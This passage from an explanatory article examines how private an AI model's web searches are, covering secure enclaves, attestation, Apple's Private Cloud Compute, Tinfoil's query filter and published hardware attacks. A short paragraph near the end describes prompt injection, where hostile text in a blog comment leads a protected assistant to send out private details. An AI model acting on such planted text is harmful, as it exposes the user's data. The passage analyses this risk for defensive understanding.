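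She could also use a local collection for some questions and the web for the rest. If she kept medical guidelines and a guide to employment law on her laptop, her assistant would need to send only "perinatal psychiatrist [town]" to a search engine. By the earlier estimates, about 350 women in the town fit that query, while all three queries together almost certainly fit only her. This seems a better use of a small collection than trying to replace the web with it.

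### Answering without any search

A user can also turn web search off and rely on what the model learned in training. How much accuracy this loses depends heavily on the question. In March 2025, OpenAI reported that a version of GPT-4o with web search correctly answered 90% of the short factual questions in its SimpleQA test. GPT-4o without search answered 38% correctly.

That gap is probably larger than most users would notice, because the test's questions were chosen to be hard for GPT-4, and newer models remember more. The teacher might lose very little when she asks about the general risks of lithium, but a model that tried to name a local psychiatrist from memory might give her an old address or invent a practice.

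### How secure hardware shuts out the operator

Normally, whoever runs a server can read what is on it. Secure hardware separates the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it and from the person whose data it processes, as Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) puts it. A typical service works like this:

1. The processor encrypts the protected area's memory and blocks other software on the machine, including the operator's, from reading it.
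2. As the protected software loads, the chip calculates a hash of it, called a measurement. Any change to the software changes the measurement.
3. The protected software creates a public key. The chip puts this key and the measurement in a report and signs it with a secret key that traces back to the chip's maker.
4. The user's device checks the signature and compares the measurement with a list of approved software. This check is called remote attestation.
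5. If everything matches, the device uses the public key to encrypt the conversation, or a key that unlocks it, so that only the protected area can read it.

Attestation lets the device check which program is running, but not whether the program is harmless. Approved software that copied every conversation to a log would still pass the check, so someone independent also has to examine the software.

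### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a user's device gives the key for decrypting a request only to servers running software listed in a public log. Apple publishes that software so researchers can look for flaws. The servers have no remote login or general-purpose logging, and they delete each request after answering it.

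Apple also plans for an attacker who physically breaks into a server. A relay run by another company hides the user's IP address, and only a small group of servers can decrypt any one request. Someone who broke into a single server could read some requests but couldn't target a particular user.

In June 2026, Apple began extending the system to Google's data centres, using processors from Intel and Nvidia. Apple said it would also publish this software and phase in the full protections over the summer. According to Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy*, the arrangement's security rested largely on Apple's word until outsiders could inspect it.

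These protections cover the model that reads the request, but Apple handles web searches differently. *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (Welch, 2026) reports that Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, said of users' requests, "They're never stored." He added that queries about current events would pass through Apple's in-house system. But Apple's *Search & Privacy*, dated October 2026, says that when Siri needs the web, it may send Apple all or part of the request, which Apple may store. Apple doesn't link these searches to the user's account, but uses them to improve its search results.

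So if the teacher asked Siri about lithium, Apple might be able to read and keep the search even if it couldn't read her conversation. For searches typed into Safari or Spotlight, Apple uses a random identifier that changes several times an hour. If Siri's searches work the same way, three queries sent within a few seconds would usually share an identifier, and Apple could read them together.

### When a protected assistant uses an outside search engine

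Tinfoil, a company that runs a private chat assistant in secure hardware, describes the same gap in *How We Implemented Private AI Web Search* (2026). Its assistant writes a query inside the protected area and sends it over an encrypted connection to Exa, a search company. Tinfoil can't read the query, but Exa has to read it to run the search. With Ben Mokhtar and colleagues' X-Search relay, the search engine also receives the user's query, although the relay adds decoys.

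Exa receives Tinfoil's network address and an account key that all of Tinfoil's users share, so it can't tell which user sent a query. Exa has also agreed by contract not to keep queries. Tinfoil points out that both companies could still be legally compelled to compare the times of their traffic, which could link a person to a query because Tinfoil has so few users.

A second model inside the protected area checks each query for personal data and blocks the query if it finds any. Tinfoil tested this filter on 8,976 customer-support messages. The assistant wrote search queries for 1,955 of them, and the filter flagged 55, or about 3%, for details such as bank account and passport numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed the results and found four false alarms and two misses.

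That is a good result for account numbers, but the filter would probably let all three of the teacher's queries through, as would other filters of this kind. Readers can therefore infer little from the 3% about how often searches reveal somebody's health or job. Tinfoil advises especially cautious users to leave personal data out of conversations when search is on. Search is off by default, and users can also turn it off for a single message.

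Tinfoil doesn't consider prompt injection a significant risk, because Exa returns reputable sources. That reasoning is hard to accept, since Tenable showed that hostile text could sit in a reader's comment on an ordinary blog. Secure hardware wouldn't prevent such an attack, because the approved software itself would be sending the private details out.

### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers have broken the protection on Intel and AMD chips several times since 2025. Some of these attacks require a device fitted between the processor and its memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that many current chips encrypt the same data at the same memory address identically each time, so an attacker who records the encrypted data can look for repeats and work out what they mean. TEE.fail, published in October 2025, used this weakness to extract secret keys.

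AMD said it had no plans to fix the problem because its protection was never meant to cover physical attacks (AMD, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Intel took the same position (Intel, *TEE.fail*, 2025). The Hacker News (2025) reported that there was no evidence anyone had used the attack outside research.

De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, describe a small, cheap device that stops new data from reaching memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. They used it to forge attestation reports on Intel's system. A forged report is especially serious because the user's device relies on it to determine where to send a conversation.

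Other attacks need only software, though the attacker must already control the machine, as its operator does:

- *Mior* (2026) reads and changes protected memory on AMD machines, and can forge attestation reports.
- *SKYFALL* recovers private data left behind in an AMD processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. AMD has registered it as a security vulnerability.
- *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracts a root secret behind the keys that sign attestation reports, on AMD's first generation of chips with this protection.

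Attestation can also fail even when the chip works properly. A user's device may check a genuine protected server and then encrypt its data for a different, compromised one, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). Researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affects Private Processing, Meta's system for WhatsApp.

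Guarded data centres make it harder for outsiders to attach a device to a server, but they offer less protection against the company that runs the data centre, which secure hardware is supposed to shut out. Apple's arrangement with Google uses Intel's technology, so DDRop is relevant to it. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that Apple keeps a public record of the hardware and, for the most sensitive components, requires attestation based on technology from at least two independent makers. A forged Intel report should therefore not be enough by itself.

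Even with these weaknesses, secure hardware makes it much harder for an operator to read users' conversations. The operator of an ordinary hosted assistant can read them without attacking anything.

### Whom the teacher still has to trust

| Arrangement | Who can read her query | Whom she has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted assistant with the provider's own index | The assistant provider | The assistant provider, with everything |
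| Assistant and collection on her laptop | Nobody else | The makers of her laptop and its software |
| Collection on her employer's server, with a local assistant | Possibly her employer | Her employer |
| Assistant in secure hardware, with an outside search engine | The search provider | The chip's maker, whoever checked the software, and the search provider |

Secure hardware requires users to trust the chip's maker instead of the operator. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), users of AMD's system have to trust that AMD put no backdoor in the chip, keeps its root keys safe and has no exploitable flaws in its security firmware. Few users could check any of this. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that users can't yet fully verify any private AI service of this kind.

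A company could put the search index in secure hardware along with the assistant, so that the query never left the protected area. But a web-scale index would be too large for the protected memory of one machine. If the software fetched pieces of the index from ordinary disks, the operator could see which pieces it fetched, even if the pieces were encrypted, and might guess the subject of the query. Hiding which pieces were fetched would require something like the oblivious RAM in Compass, which makes every search slower.
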